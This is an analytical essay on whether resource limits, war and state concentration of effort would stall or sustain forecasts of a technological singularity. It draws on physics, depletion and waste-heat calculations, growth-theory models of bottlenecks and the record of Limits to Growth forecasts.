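# Resource limits, war and state effort in forecasts of a technological singularity

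## The objection, the reply and what each must show

A technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technology, usually through self-improving artificial intelligence (AI), advances too fast for people to predict or control. Most versions take their mechanism from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In the 1960s, he reasoned that a machine able to surpass any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. He called this feedback loop, in which each round of improvement speeds up the next, an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a wider public in 1993, when he forecast greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil linked the singularity to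 the long exponential rise in computing power per dollar and predicted it for 2045.

Some critics argue that finite energy and materials will stall accelerating technology before a singularity. This is the resource objection. Some defenders of singularity forecasts answer with the concentration reply, which holds that scarcity or war would focus the remaining resources on research and so sustain technological progress.

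The strength of the resource objection depends on where the growth comes from. Adding machines requires more chips, power stations, factories and mines, while better software gets more out of computers that already exist. Kurzweil reports that between 1945 and 1985, better algorithms cut the number of operations in one standard type of physics calculation by a factor of 300,000, not counting hardware gains. Yet he bases his forecast on hardware because he finds its gains steadier, and he says he does not rely on further software progress. This makes his forecast more vulnerable to the resource objection than it had to be.

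### Where the objection comes from

The objection grew out of an older argument about oil. Peak-oil writers of the 2000s held that world oil production was near its maximum and would then decline, and some of them, such as the Russian-American engineer Dmitry Orlov, expected industrial society to collapse as a result. In *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity*, the philosopher Kent Peacock (2017) applied that literature to AI, citing the geologist Kenneth Deffeyes on life after the oil peak and the anthropologist Joseph Tainter on why complex societies collapse. Peacock thinks that Kurzweil and others greatly underestimate how far technology depends on a healthy biosphere, so he worries about climate change and the loss of species as well as depletion. He wants work on information technology to continue, but he denies that anyone can count on hypothetical advances in AI to solve humanity's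 ecological problems. He would rather rely on human ingenuity, which has brought the species through earlier crises. A defender of the singularity can cite the same record and ask why ingenuity should fail this time.

The British physicist Richard Jones, a critic of transhumanism, argues that technological progress happens only if societies choose it and pay for it. He has pointed to energy as a field where progress is slow.

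The philosopher David Thorstad gives the most careful statement of the objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He defines the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a break in human history, and he disputes the predicted growth rate. Two of his five arguments concern resources.

One argument is about bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Thorstad applies this to computing hardware, which depends on mining, building plants and capital equipment, and generating and distributing large amounts of energy. A lag in any one of these is enough to hold up the loop. People may well speed up each of them, but he finds it implausible that they will make all of them thousands of times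 more efficient overnight.

Thorstad's other resource argument uses Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, as an example of what happens to fast growth. Packing transistors more densely raised the energy running through each circuit and the risk of overheating. New chip factories came to cost billions of dollars. The smallest transistors shrank to about ten times the diameter of an atom. He expects similar obstacles to slow growth on any path to better AI. He does not claim that a singularity is physically impossible, but he puts the burden of proof on those who forecast one and thinks they have not met it.

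A point about growth curves underlies both arguments. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a Stanford student project, summarises the physicist Theodore Modis's version, which is that growth that looks exponential usually turns out to be the lower half of an S-curve, which flattens as it nears a ceiling. The examples are oil production and world population. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend exponential growth. But the lower half of an S-curve gives little information about the height of the ceiling, which is what the two sides dispute.

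### Kurzweil's answer and the LessWrong dispute

Kurzweil called this objection "the criticism from Malthus", after the English economist who predicted in 1798 that population would outrun food. He grants that exponential trends end, as when rabbits brought to Australia multiply until the land can feed no more of them. Computing also has a limit, he says, but it lies far beyond the changes he forecasts because processing one bit takes extremely little matter and energy. He estimates that an ideally organised one-kilogram computer could perform about 10^42 calculations per second, about 10^16 times the capacity of all biological brains today. He put the world's power needs in 2030 at thirty trillion watts, which solar panels could supply by capturing 0.03 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

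The ceiling may well be that high, but the supply of power and chips might still not rise fast enough on the way there. Kurzweil's answer to this problem is weaker, because he relies on extremely cheap solar panels made with nanotechnology, which would themselves be products of the acceleration that needs the power. Thorstad could therefore accept every figure in the passage and still expect a slowdown.

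Both sides can also use the case against Malthus. In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), the historian Bret Devereaux argues that Malthus mistook the start of a population boom, which happens once in each society, for a permanent law. World population should now peak later this century at around 10.5 billion, a number that farmers can already feed, and Devereaux finds the progress of renewable energy remarkable. These points count against predictions of scarcity. But the error he describes is extrapolating from a growth spurt, and Thorstad uses the same population curve to warn against extrapolating the growth of machine intelligence.

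A livelier version of the dispute took place in June 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, under a post titled *Why safety is not safe*. The post warns against stagnation and argues that slow decline is more certain to kill us than the vivid dangers of new technology. It opens in the year 3009 with a librarian who travels by horse cart, long after people have burned the last oil, and cannot find out what brought the old civilisation down. The commenters then argued over whether running out of resources could cause such a decline.

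One of them, persuaded by Orlov's writings, expected social collapse "possibly within our lifetimes". On this view, losing cheap energy was only part of the problem, because fertiliser, batteries and much of industry also depend on petrochemicals, and the worst would come from wars over the last oil. A doctoral student in sociology answered that resources do not become scarce overnight. As the price rises, people use less and find or invent substitutes. The student put the chance that scarcity would halve income per head in many wealthy countries within fifty years at under one percent. Others added that chemists can make petrol from water and carbon dioxide, given enough energy from a source such as nuclear power, though at a higher cost than refining it from crude. None of this is strictly evidence, and the one percent is an amateur's guess. But the exchange shows that the two sides disagree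 about timing, specifically whether prices would rise early enough, and leave people enough spare wealth, for them to adapt.

The thread also contains an early form of the concentration reply. One commenter argued that research needs few resources. Laboratories "won't take too much stuff", so even a much poorer society could keep them going, and new technology would in time unlock resources that had been out of reach. The commenter suggested that a government could tax everyone roughly 10 percent and set roughly 10 percent of the population to science. One objection was that a population of subsistence farmers may not have 10 percent to spare (the commenter came down to 5 or 2). Another was that a ruler with the last barrels of oil may have other uses for them, since tanks and warplanes, somebody wrote, will be the last vehicles to run out of fuel.

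### Six premises

The resource objection goes through only if all of the following hold:

1. Acceleration needs growing physical inputs.
2. The supply of those inputs cannot keep pace.
3. Substitutes and gains in efficiency come too late.

The concentration reply has premises of its own:

4. Scarcity redirects research towards the scarce thing.
5. A state can concentrate what remains on that research.
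6. The result is general and lasting progress, and more than a few devices.

Kurzweil's own account supports the claim that acceleration needs growing inputs. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* he describes a loop in which a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and its rate of growth increases. Thorstad cites an economic study which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that Moore's law continued only because of huge increases in labour and capital. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term futures, argues in *Energy requirements of the singularity* that nobody knows whether an intelligence explosion would also need large inputs. Superintelligence might require a vast search through data and a great deal of energy, or it might require only a few clever insights and little energy, in which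 case the objection fails at its first step.

The claims about supply and substitutes depend on speed. The sociology student's answer assumed that a resource runs down slowly, with years of rising prices as a warning. A singularity would instead create a surge in demand. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad quotes, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and has grown a thousandfold before month 18. Opening a mine usually takes far longer. *Potential Economic and Energy Indicators of Inflection in Complexity* makes the same point with a longer series. If life, humans and civilisation began about five billion, five million and five thousand years ago, the next two stages on that pattern would last five years and then two days, too short a time to develop new sources of energy. The objection is therefore stronger against fast forecasts, even if resources in the ground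 are ample, than against slow ones, which leave time for substitution.

Kurzweil again replies that scarcity redirects research, though he means limits on a technology more than shortages of a material. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he argues that pressure to find a new approach rises as the limits of the old one become apparent. For example, when engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further, transistors replaced them. This is one success, but his argument requires the pressure to produce a successor every time.

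War is a special case of pressure. In comments on the blog post *War and technological progress* (2015), one reader suggested that war can help technology because societies at peace spend too little on research. Another said the Thirty Years' War produced some new tactics but no new technology. Neither comment offers data, and they leave open what sort of war, and what sort of state fighting it, would help technology. The history of computing can't settle the question either, because nobody has seen how the trend in chip progress changes when chip-making countries fight each other. The independent writer Gwern notes in *Slowing Moore's Law* that the chip industry's six decades of steady progress were unusually peaceful for the nations that mattered, including Japan, Taiwan and the United States.

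Defenders of the reply most easily forget the requirement that progress be general and lasting. Their favourite example is the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb by concentrating scarce people and materials on one goal. Building one device does not demonstrate the rise in the ability to invent things of every kind that a singularity requires.

### A limit, a delay or a collapse

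People who say that resources will "stop" the singularity may mean any of three outcomes.

A limit caps the level that technology can reach. It rules out the forecast only if it is below the level at which machines design machines better than people do. Concentrating effort cannot overcome a true physical limit.

If there is only a delay, a singularity could still happen, but later. Thorstad's arguments mostly support a delay or slower growth throughout. A ten-year delay would matter little except to forecasts that name a year, but a delay of two centuries would refute the claim that AI will transform the world within decades. The concentration reply is strongest against a delay, because a determined state might shorten the wait for a power source or a substitute.

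A collapse is a loss of abilities that a society already has. The peak-oil writers feared this, and it would remove both the laboratories and the state on which the reply depends. Commenters on *Why safety is not safe* also disagreed about whether a collapse would be permanent. Some argued that miners have exhausted the ores within reach of medieval tools, so a second industrial revolution might never start. Others replied that the ruins of cities would be richer ore than any natural deposit. One commenter imagined a nuclear war over fuel in 2050 and a famine that killed nine people in ten, and still thought technological civilisation was more likely than not to rise again.

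### Which evidence bears on which premise

Physics and growth theory bear on whether acceleration needs growing inputs. Physics sets a minimum for the energy a computation uses. Growth theory uses the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If firms can easily replace electricity with labour or better software, the elasticity is high and a shortage of electricity reduces output only a little. If the elasticity is below 1, a scarce input can cap output however plentiful the other inputs become, which is Thorstad's bottleneck in economic terms.

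Records can show whether supply can keep pace. Forecasts of exhaustion, from *The Limits to Growth* in 1972 to the predicted dates for peak oil, have had time to come true or fail. The current construction of data centres offers a direct test. Its scale is usually measured in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

How late substitutes arrive and how far research is redirected are nearly the same question, seen from opposite sides, so the same evidence bears on both. When scarcity or price steers invention towards saving or replacing a scarce input, economists call it "induced innovation". To separate it from invention that would have happened anyway, they look for natural experiments, which are events outside the researcher's control, such as a blockade, that hit some places or industries harder than others and so allow a comparison.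 Case histories of wartime substitutes show how many years the work took and what people knew at the start, which statistics leave out.

The best evidence on a state's power to concentrate resources compares programmes with different means and different results, because a list of successes would prove only that some programmes succeed. The claim of general and lasting progress needs figures for whole economies over long periods. Economists' usual measure is total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. It rises when the same workers and machines produce more. Any gain has to be set against crowding out, the loss of other research or production when a state programme takes the people, money or materials. If a government moves a chemist from dyes to explosives, a history of the explosives programme will usually record what the chemist contributed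 there but not the work on dyes that was lost.

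## What physics and growth theory say about finite inputs

A fuel reserve that would last for centuries at today's rate of use can run out within decades if use keeps growing. A short formula shows how much this growth shortens the reserve's life, and how little it helps to find more fuel.

### How long a fixed stock lasts

Suppose a society burns D units of energy a year, has a stock R left, and increases its use at a steady rate r. After t years it burns De^(rt) a year, where e is about 2.718, and in total it has burned (D/r)(e^(rt) − 1). The stock runs out when that total equals R. Solving for t gives

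t = ln(rR/D + 1) / r

where ln is the natural logarithm. People who say that a country has "fifty years of gas" are quoting R/D, the life of the stock without growth. In the formula R/D is inside the logarithm, which rises very slowly, while the growth rate divides the whole expression. If the stock is large, doubling it adds only about (ln 2)/r years, which is the time demand takes to double once. At 15 percent growth that is under five years.

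Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, use this formula to argue that AI is bringing the limits of growth much closer. Their estimates for coal, oil, gas and uranium add up to about 644,000 exajoules (EJ, 10^18 joules), and they put world energy use at 633 EJ a year. If energy use didn't grow, these fuels would last about a thousand years. They would last 115 years at 3 percent annual growth and 34 years at 15 percent.

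They then add deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen in seawater that fusion reactors could burn if engineers ever make them commercial. The oceans hold about 24 million times as much energy in this form as all the other fuels together. With no growth in energy use, it would last 25 billion years. At 15 percent growth, it would last 147 years, which is 113 years longer than the other fuels would last at the same rate.

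This does little to weaken a forecast about the next few decades. By the time the deuterium ran out, energy use would have grown by a factor of more than three billion, and any singularity that growth could produce would surely have happened long before. The formula also assumes that demand grows at the same rate until the deuterium is gone, but Nachtrieb and Smith themselves expect more expensive electricity, more efficient chips and a shortage of training data to slow AI's growth before then.

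### Sunlight and waste heat

Sunlight does not run out, but it arrives at a fixed rate. About 5.5 million EJ reaches the Earth each year, some 8,600 times the energy people now use. If demand grew by 15 percent a year from 633 EJ, it would equal all of this sunlight in 60 years.

Heat sets another limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly redirect energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but fuels, nuclear reactors and power beamed down from space add to the total. The planet then warms until it radiates the extra heat away. Because radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, the extra heat needed to bring the surface from temperature T₀ to T is

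extra heat = absorbed sunlight × ((T/T₀)⁴ − 1).

Nachtrieb and Smith find that at 15 percent growth the surface would reach the boiling point of water after 67 years. They start from about 255 kelvin (−18 °C), the temperature the surface would have without the greenhouse effect. If the calculation starts from the actual average of about 288 kelvin and keeps the greenhouse effect at its present strength, the surface would reach the boiling point after 62 years.

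People would suffer well before that. Waste heat alone would warm the Earth by 3 °C once energy use reached about 162,000 EJ a year, 256 times the present level. The table shows when this would happen for different starting points and growth rates.

| Limit | Energy use at the limit (EJ a year) | Years from 633 EJ at 15% growth | Years from 1.5 EJ at 15% growth | Years from 633 EJ at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
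| Waste heat warms the Earth by 3 °C | 162,000 | 37 | 77 | 185 |
| Demand equals all sunlight reaching Earth | 5.5 million | 60 | 101 | 302 |
| Waste heat boils the surface, starting from 288 K | 6.9 million | 62 | 102 | 310 |

The column that starts from 1.5 EJ is the fairer test of AI. Nachtrieb and Smith apply 15 percent annual growth to all the world's energy use, but that is the recent growth rate of data centres, a small industry. They label it AI, although data centres do much else. Data centres used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly 1.5 EJ. Starting from that figure instead of 633 EJ delays each date by ln(633/1.5)/0.15, or about 40 years. Energy use in the rest of the economy grows by only 2 or 3 percent a year, too slowly to change these dates much.

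The paper is a preprint and contains other errors. The entries for current fuel production add up to 450 EJ, and the figure for gas, given as 48, should be about 148. The paper gives about 2050 as the date when AI's electricity use overtakes everyone else's, but its own growth rates put that date in the late 2050s. These errors don't matter much to the main result, because the dates depend on the logarithm of the stock, so a larger stock or an error in its size changes them little. Starting from 450 EJ instead of 633 would move the dates by a little over two years. The table leaves out climate feedbacks, which would bring the 3 °C date forward, but only by about seven years even if they tripled the warming from each unit of heat.

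Kurzweil's date of 2045 is compatible with every row of the table, as is a date a decade or so later, even with the harshest starting point. The heat limit is a bigger problem for forecasts that combine very fast growth with heavy use of hardware. If data centres had to grow in step with the thousandfold rise in Bostrom's model, they would need about 1,500 EJ a year, more than twice what the whole world uses now. That is physically possible, but builders would have to put up the power stations in a year and a half.

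The ecologist Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, gives a reason to treat energy as the basic limit. He argues that people with extreme technology could use energy to recover minerals they have scattered through the environment, so many separate shortages would become a shortage of energy. He expects superintelligence to loosen resource limits at first, but if it also speeds up growth, the economy could soon use up the gain and reach the waste-heat limit, which applies to both fusion and space-based solar power. He also allows that scarce elements might limit the number of intelligent machines without stopping each one from becoming more capable.

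### The least energy a computation can use

The dates above assume that more computing needs proportionally more energy. Chips have become far more efficient over time, so the next question is how far that can go. The relevant floor is Landauer's limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, state it as a minimum energy for each bit of information that a computer erases:

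energy per bit ≥ k_B T ln 2

Here T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This minimum exists because erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, and the lost information must leave the machine as heat.

Nvidia's H100, the leading data-centre chip of 2023, has an advertised peak of about 4 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second and draws about 700 watts. At that rate it uses 1.75 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, some 60 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. The comparison is rough because each operation erases many bits, and the number depends on the circuit. If an operation erases between ten and a thousand bits, the chip uses between 60,000 and 6 million times the minimum energy. Later chips are more efficient, but not by nearly enough to close this gap.

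A 100,000-fold gain in efficiency would delay every date in the table by about 77 years at 15 percent growth, but it can happen only once. While efficiency is improving, energy demand grows at the growth rate of computing demand minus the rate of improvement. Once engineers reach the floor, energy demand again grows as fast as demand for computing.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle get below it, but nobody has built such a machine on a useful scale. Better software might also get more intelligence out of each bit. But a data centre with a fixed power supply can do only a finite amount of ordinary computing. The singularity in some mathematical models, where a quantity becomes infinite on a given date, therefore cannot happen. This does not rule out a machine that designs machines better than people do, since that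 requires nothing infinite.

### One scarce input among plentiful ones

Physics can show how much energy is available, but how much its scarcity would hold back the rest of the economy depends on how easily other inputs can replace it, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

Take an economy in which energy, E, accounts for 5 percent of costs, and everything else (machines, labour, AI workers) goes into a single input, X. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is

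Y = 1 / (0.95/X + 0.05/E).

X, E and Y all start at 1, and E stays there. If X rises to 10, the denominator is 0.095 + 0.05, so output is 6.9. If X rises to 100, output is 16.8. However large X becomes, the 0.05 remains, so output can never pass 1/0.05, which is 20.

With an elasticity of 1 the formula becomes Y = X^0.95 × E^0.05. Output is then 8.9 when X is 10 and 79 when X is 100, and there is no ceiling. The same 5 percent share gives very different ceilings at other elasticities:

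| Elasticity of substitution | Output when X = 10 | Output when X = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 8.5 | 61 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 79 | none |

While X is small, the last three rows look much alike. An economist watching that economy grow from 1 to 5 would have trouble telling whether its ceiling was 20 or 8,000. The one visible sign would be energy's share of costs. At an elasticity of 0.5, that share rises from 5 percent to 34 percent when X reaches 10 and to 84 percent when X reaches 100, whereas at an elasticity of 1 it stays at 5 percent.

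Energy-saving technology raises the ceiling. If inventors double the use the economy gets from each unit of energy, the effect is the same as setting E to 2, and the ceiling becomes 40. If they improve efficiency by 2 percent every year, the ceiling also rises by 2 percent a year, and in the long run output grows only at that rate. How strongly invention responds to energy scarcity has to be estimated statistically.

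Output can grow very fast for a time even under a fixed ceiling. Going from 1 to 16.8 in ten years means average growth of about 33 percent a year, roughly ten times the usual rate for the world economy. Energy would still cap output, but the world would change beyond recognition within that decade.

The same example shows why a low elasticity makes war and blockade more dangerous. Losing half the economy's energy cuts output by 5 percent at the start, when X is 1, but by 46 percent when X is 100. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) similarly warns that damage to one link in a chain can do great harm, though he is thinking of criminals who use AI to attack a bank or a virology laboratory. An economy that has grown a long way on a fixed supply of energy also has less to spare if the state wants to concentrate resources on research.

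### When the resource runs down

The energy discussed so far arrives at a constant rate, as sunlight does, but oil is a stock that shrinks as people use it. In 1974 the American economists Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz separately asked whether an economy that depends on such a stock must decline with it.

Solow considered an elasticity of 1, a constant population and no technical progress. He found that people could keep consumption constant for ever if capital's share of income was larger than the resource's. Suppose they invest a fixed amount each year, so that the capital stock grows in proportion to time, t. If output equals K^a × R^b, where K is capital and R is now the resource used each year, output stays constant when resource use falls in proportion to t^(−a/b). Total use over all future time is then finite only if a is greater than b. If capital's share (a) is 30 percent and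 the resource's (b) is 5 percent, resource use falls in proportion to t^(−6), and a finite stock is enough.

Stiglitz added technical progress and a growing population. He found that consumption per person can hold steady if the rate of technical progress is at least the resource's share of income multiplied by the rate of population growth. With a 5 percent share and population growth of 1 percent a year, progress of 0.05 percent a year is enough.

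These reassuring results depend on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, in the example above, a unit of energy can support at most 20 units of output, so a finite stock can support only a finite total output. Production must then decline to zero unless technology keeps improving or a renewable source takes over.

Physics gives a reason to doubt that the elasticity for energy can stay at 1 for ever. An elasticity of 1 would mean that, with enough capital, people could make any quantity of goods with as little energy as they liked. But melting a tonne of steel takes a minimum amount of heat, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, so the elasticity must fall below 1 at some point. Nobody knows how far away that point is, but most tasks now use so much more energy than the minimum that the reassuring results could hold for a long time.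 Those results also concern only whether an economy can avoid decline, and a singularity requires much more.

### Labour as the weak link

Most economists who write about AI and growth worry about a different bottleneck, the tasks that only people can do. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, describes an economy in which machines take over some tasks, people do the rest, and the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. As machines improve, the goods they make become cheap and spending shifts to the things that only people can do. Growth ends up depending on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The economist William Baumol described this shift in spending in the 1960s and called it the cost disease.

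In one of their examples, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the economy approaches full automation without reaching it. Growth settles at a steady rate, and workers still receive about two-thirds of national income because the few tasks they perform have become so valuable. They show that the same mechanism can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

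Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify this idea using an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. If software, about 2 percent of the American economy, became infinitely productive, total output would rise by only about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. If AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, a third of the economy, output would rise by a little under a fifth at 0.3. For 95 percent of tasks, output would rise by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity. At 0.5 this factor is 20, the same ceiling as in the energy example, because human labour limits output here as energy did there.

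Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, let workers move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If humans still do 10 percent of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold, compared with tenfold if workers stay in their old jobs. Reallocating energy would help less, because automated tasks still use it.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have across American business since 1950, annual growth rises from 2 percent to about 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth is near 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower simulation, the paths that end in explosion and stagnation are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

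The draft is preliminary, and its evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The authors asked ChatGPT how fast firms had automated tasks in the past, a step they call "heroic". When they halve its estimate of the automation rate, the minimum gap between the progress of machines and workers in American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In one version of the draft, growth reached 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger Bayesian Investor, discussing that version in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that much of the disagreement between the two groups is about how seriously to take weak links.

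The infinite income in the fast simulation bears on the resource objection because the model includes capital, labour and ideas but no energy or land. Once machines can do every task, no input in the model is scarce, so nothing stops the explosion. In a real economy, full automation would remove the limit set by human labour but not the physical limits. If energy were fixed and the elasticity were 0.5, income would again have a ceiling.

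### How much room there is

Erdil and Besiroglu think the odds are about even that AI that can replace human labour would cause explosive growth this century. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30 percent above its previous peak. They consider nine objections and judge it "very unlikely" that fundamental physical limits would prevent such growth.

Their reason is that the limits are far away. People use about 0.01 percent of the energy that reaches the Earth from the Sun. Physics seems to allow 10⁴⁰ calculations a year on Earth. By one estimate of the human brain's computing power, that is enough to run 10¹⁷ virtual workers, about ten million times the present population. That many calculations would fit within the heat limit, but only with much better chips. If computing used as much energy as it would take to warm the Earth by 3 °C, each calculation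 could use about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. That is several thousand times Landauer's minimum for a bit, but about one ten-thousandth of what an H100 uses for a simple operation.

They are more cautious about land, energy and capital, and think limits on their supply are only "unlikely" to block explosive growth. People have built on about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and energy use has even more room to grow, so output could increase about a hundredfold without any gain in efficiency. At 30 percent a year, that would take about 18 years. A 256-fold increase would take 21 years, and its waste heat would warm the Earth by 3 °C if none of the energy came from sunlight collected on the ground. Physical limits therefore would not prevent explosive growth from starting, but they could end it within a generation.

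For capital, they ask how quickly people can build. China has sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and has managed about 15 percent in a single year. Explosive growth would need twice that peak rate, though AI would help. They also make a cruder estimate from history. Since farming began, growth has sped up about thirtyfold and one new bottleneck, slow population growth, has appeared. A simple statistical rule gives a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up by a further factor of ten. They put the actual risk much lower, but a rule applied to one event can't support much confidence either way.

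More output pays for more machines and research, which raise output again. Growth accelerates only if each round raises output enough. Using an estimate of how quickly ideas are becoming harder to find in the American economy, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth will accelerate if doubling every input people can accumulate raises output by at least 60 percent. Doubling all inputs, including land and energy, should double output. The gain is smaller if some inputs are fixed, but they think it would still reach the threshold.

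That may be true at first but not later. In the energy example, raising X by 1 percent initially raises output by 0.95 percent. The effect weakens as energy becomes the bottleneck, and it falls below the threshold when X is about 9. By then the extra inputs have multiplied output by 6.4. Growth can continue after that, but it no longer accelerates unless technology allows more output per unit of energy. With an elasticity of 1, the effect never weakens. The disagreement therefore again depends on the elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from 0.45 to 0.87, but these are for capital and labour. They provide little evidence about energy and none about an economy a hundred times larger than ours.

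### The inputs to AI research

AI research is a small part of the world economy and could speed up a great deal while steel and housing did not. To assess the prospect of an intelligence explosion, it might therefore be better to study how AI progress depends on its own inputs than to study the economy as a whole.

Jafari and colleagues give a simple condition for runaway growth. Suppose capability, I, improves at the rate aI^p, for some constant a. If p is 1, capability grows exponentially. If p is greater than 1, it becomes infinite after I₀^(1−p)/(a(p−1)) years, where I₀ is its starting value. This time depends strongly on p. With I₀ equal to 1 and a equal to 0.1, it is 10 years if p is 2 and 100 years if p is 1.1. Jafari and colleagues treat a data centre's power supply, cooling and memory as caps on the rate of improvement. If improvement reaches a cap, its rate stops rising with capability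 and the runaway ends.

A fixed stock of chips can support a growing number of AI researchers if each one needs less computation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates making AI systems more capable from reducing the computation needed to run them. Greater efficiency lets a laboratory run more copies on the same hardware, and in the paper's model these extra copies contribute to growth as a rising population does in ordinary growth theory. Without efficiency gains, the number of automated researchers stays constant and cannot sustain exponential progress, however capable the researchers are. For progress to accelerate, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both capability and efficiency. Because efficiency gains can stretch a limited supply of power, resource limits are a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion driven by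 software, as long as researchers keep finding such gains.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and however many clever programs they have, they must carry out a large training run to learn its result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds experiments, data and human judgement to a model of the feedback loop. Any of these can weaken the loop if it is a strong complement to the other inputs and grows more slowly than they do. The mathematics is the same as in the energy example, with computing power as the scarce input.

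Economists can try to measure this elasticity now, unlike the one for the distant future. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In its main estimate, computing power and research labour are strong substitutes, which would allow an explosion on existing hardware. But the result is highly sensitive to the form of the model. Scarce chips matter little if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but the supply of chips and power limits the speed of progress if they have to test each idea at the scale of the largest current systems.

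Growth theory can show what follows from either answer, but not which is correct. Every model described here assumes a value for the elasticity, and the data come from years when human researchers did nearly all the work and computing power was expanding rapidly. There are no data yet from a laboratory with a million automated researchers and a fixed supply of chips.

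## How forecasts of scarcity and of acceleration have fared

Most of the famous forecasts old enough to check against events predicted scarcity, but one predicted runaway acceleration and gave a date for it.

### How World3 produces a collapse

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972) for the Club of Rome, a think tank. The book presented twelve scenarios for the years 1900 to 2100 from a computer model, World3. The authors said the scenarios were meant to show how the modelled system behaves, not to predict the future.

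World3 tracks stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down. The main ones are people, industrial capital, farmland, pollution and non-renewable resources. The model treats all fuels and metals as a single resource. Two feedback loops drive growth. A larger population has more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later, and more factories produce more goods, including new factories.

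The resource only shrinks, and extracting what remains takes more and more capital. In the original equations, extraction uses 5 percent of industrial capital while at least 60 percent of the resource is left, 10 percent when half is left, and 50 percent when 30 percent is left. If cumulative use grows by 4 percent a year, the share rises from 10 to 50 percent in eight or nine years. Too little capital then remains to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output falls, farms get fewer machines and less fertiliser, food runs short and the death rate rises.

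Delays turn this into an overshoot, in which the population grows past the level the economy can support. Parents in the model take 20 years to notice that children are living longer and to plan smaller families. Pollution also takes 20 years to cause harm.

This is the standard run. A second run doubles the resource, and collapse still occurs, but pollution causes it. Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, puts the peak of industrial output in the 1972 scenarios at 2010 for the standard run and 2025 for the doubled resource. Doubling the resource therefore delays the peak by about 15 years, close to what the depletion formula gives for demand growing at 4 or 5 percent a year.

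World3 contains no prices, and critics including Robert Solow objected that it therefore leaves out substitution. Foresight Institute's *More on Limits to Growth* adds that deposits vary in how hard they are to extract, so the price climbs gradually and output levels off instead of crashing. In World3 the cost of extraction also rises, but nobody in the model responds by using less or looking for substitutes.

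### Why fifty years of data do not settle it

Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, compared data on ten variables with four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model. For each variable, she asked which scenario came closest to the data in level and rate of change. She allowed ties, so the matches add up to more than ten even though two variables matched no scenario.

| Scenario | What it assumes | How growth ends | Times closest to the data | Gap from actual population |
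|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Past trends continue | Collapse from depletion | 4 | −6% |
| Doubled resources | Twice the resource | Collapse from pollution | 6 | −5% |
| Comprehensive technology | Doubled resources and very fast technical progress | Decline as technology grows costlier, no collapse | 7 | −5% |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, plus limits on output and family size | Levels off | 3 | −11% |

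Herrington concludes that growth will probably halt within about a decade, because both of the best-fitting scenarios show this. But in both, the halt comes after the period the data cover. The four scenarios differ little before 2020, so even the worst fit is off by only 11 percent on population. The technology scenario came closest on human welfare because its error in the rate of change was 40 percent, within her limit of 50 percent. Two others exceeded that limit, at 62 and 67 percent, and she notes that one more year of data could reverse the result.

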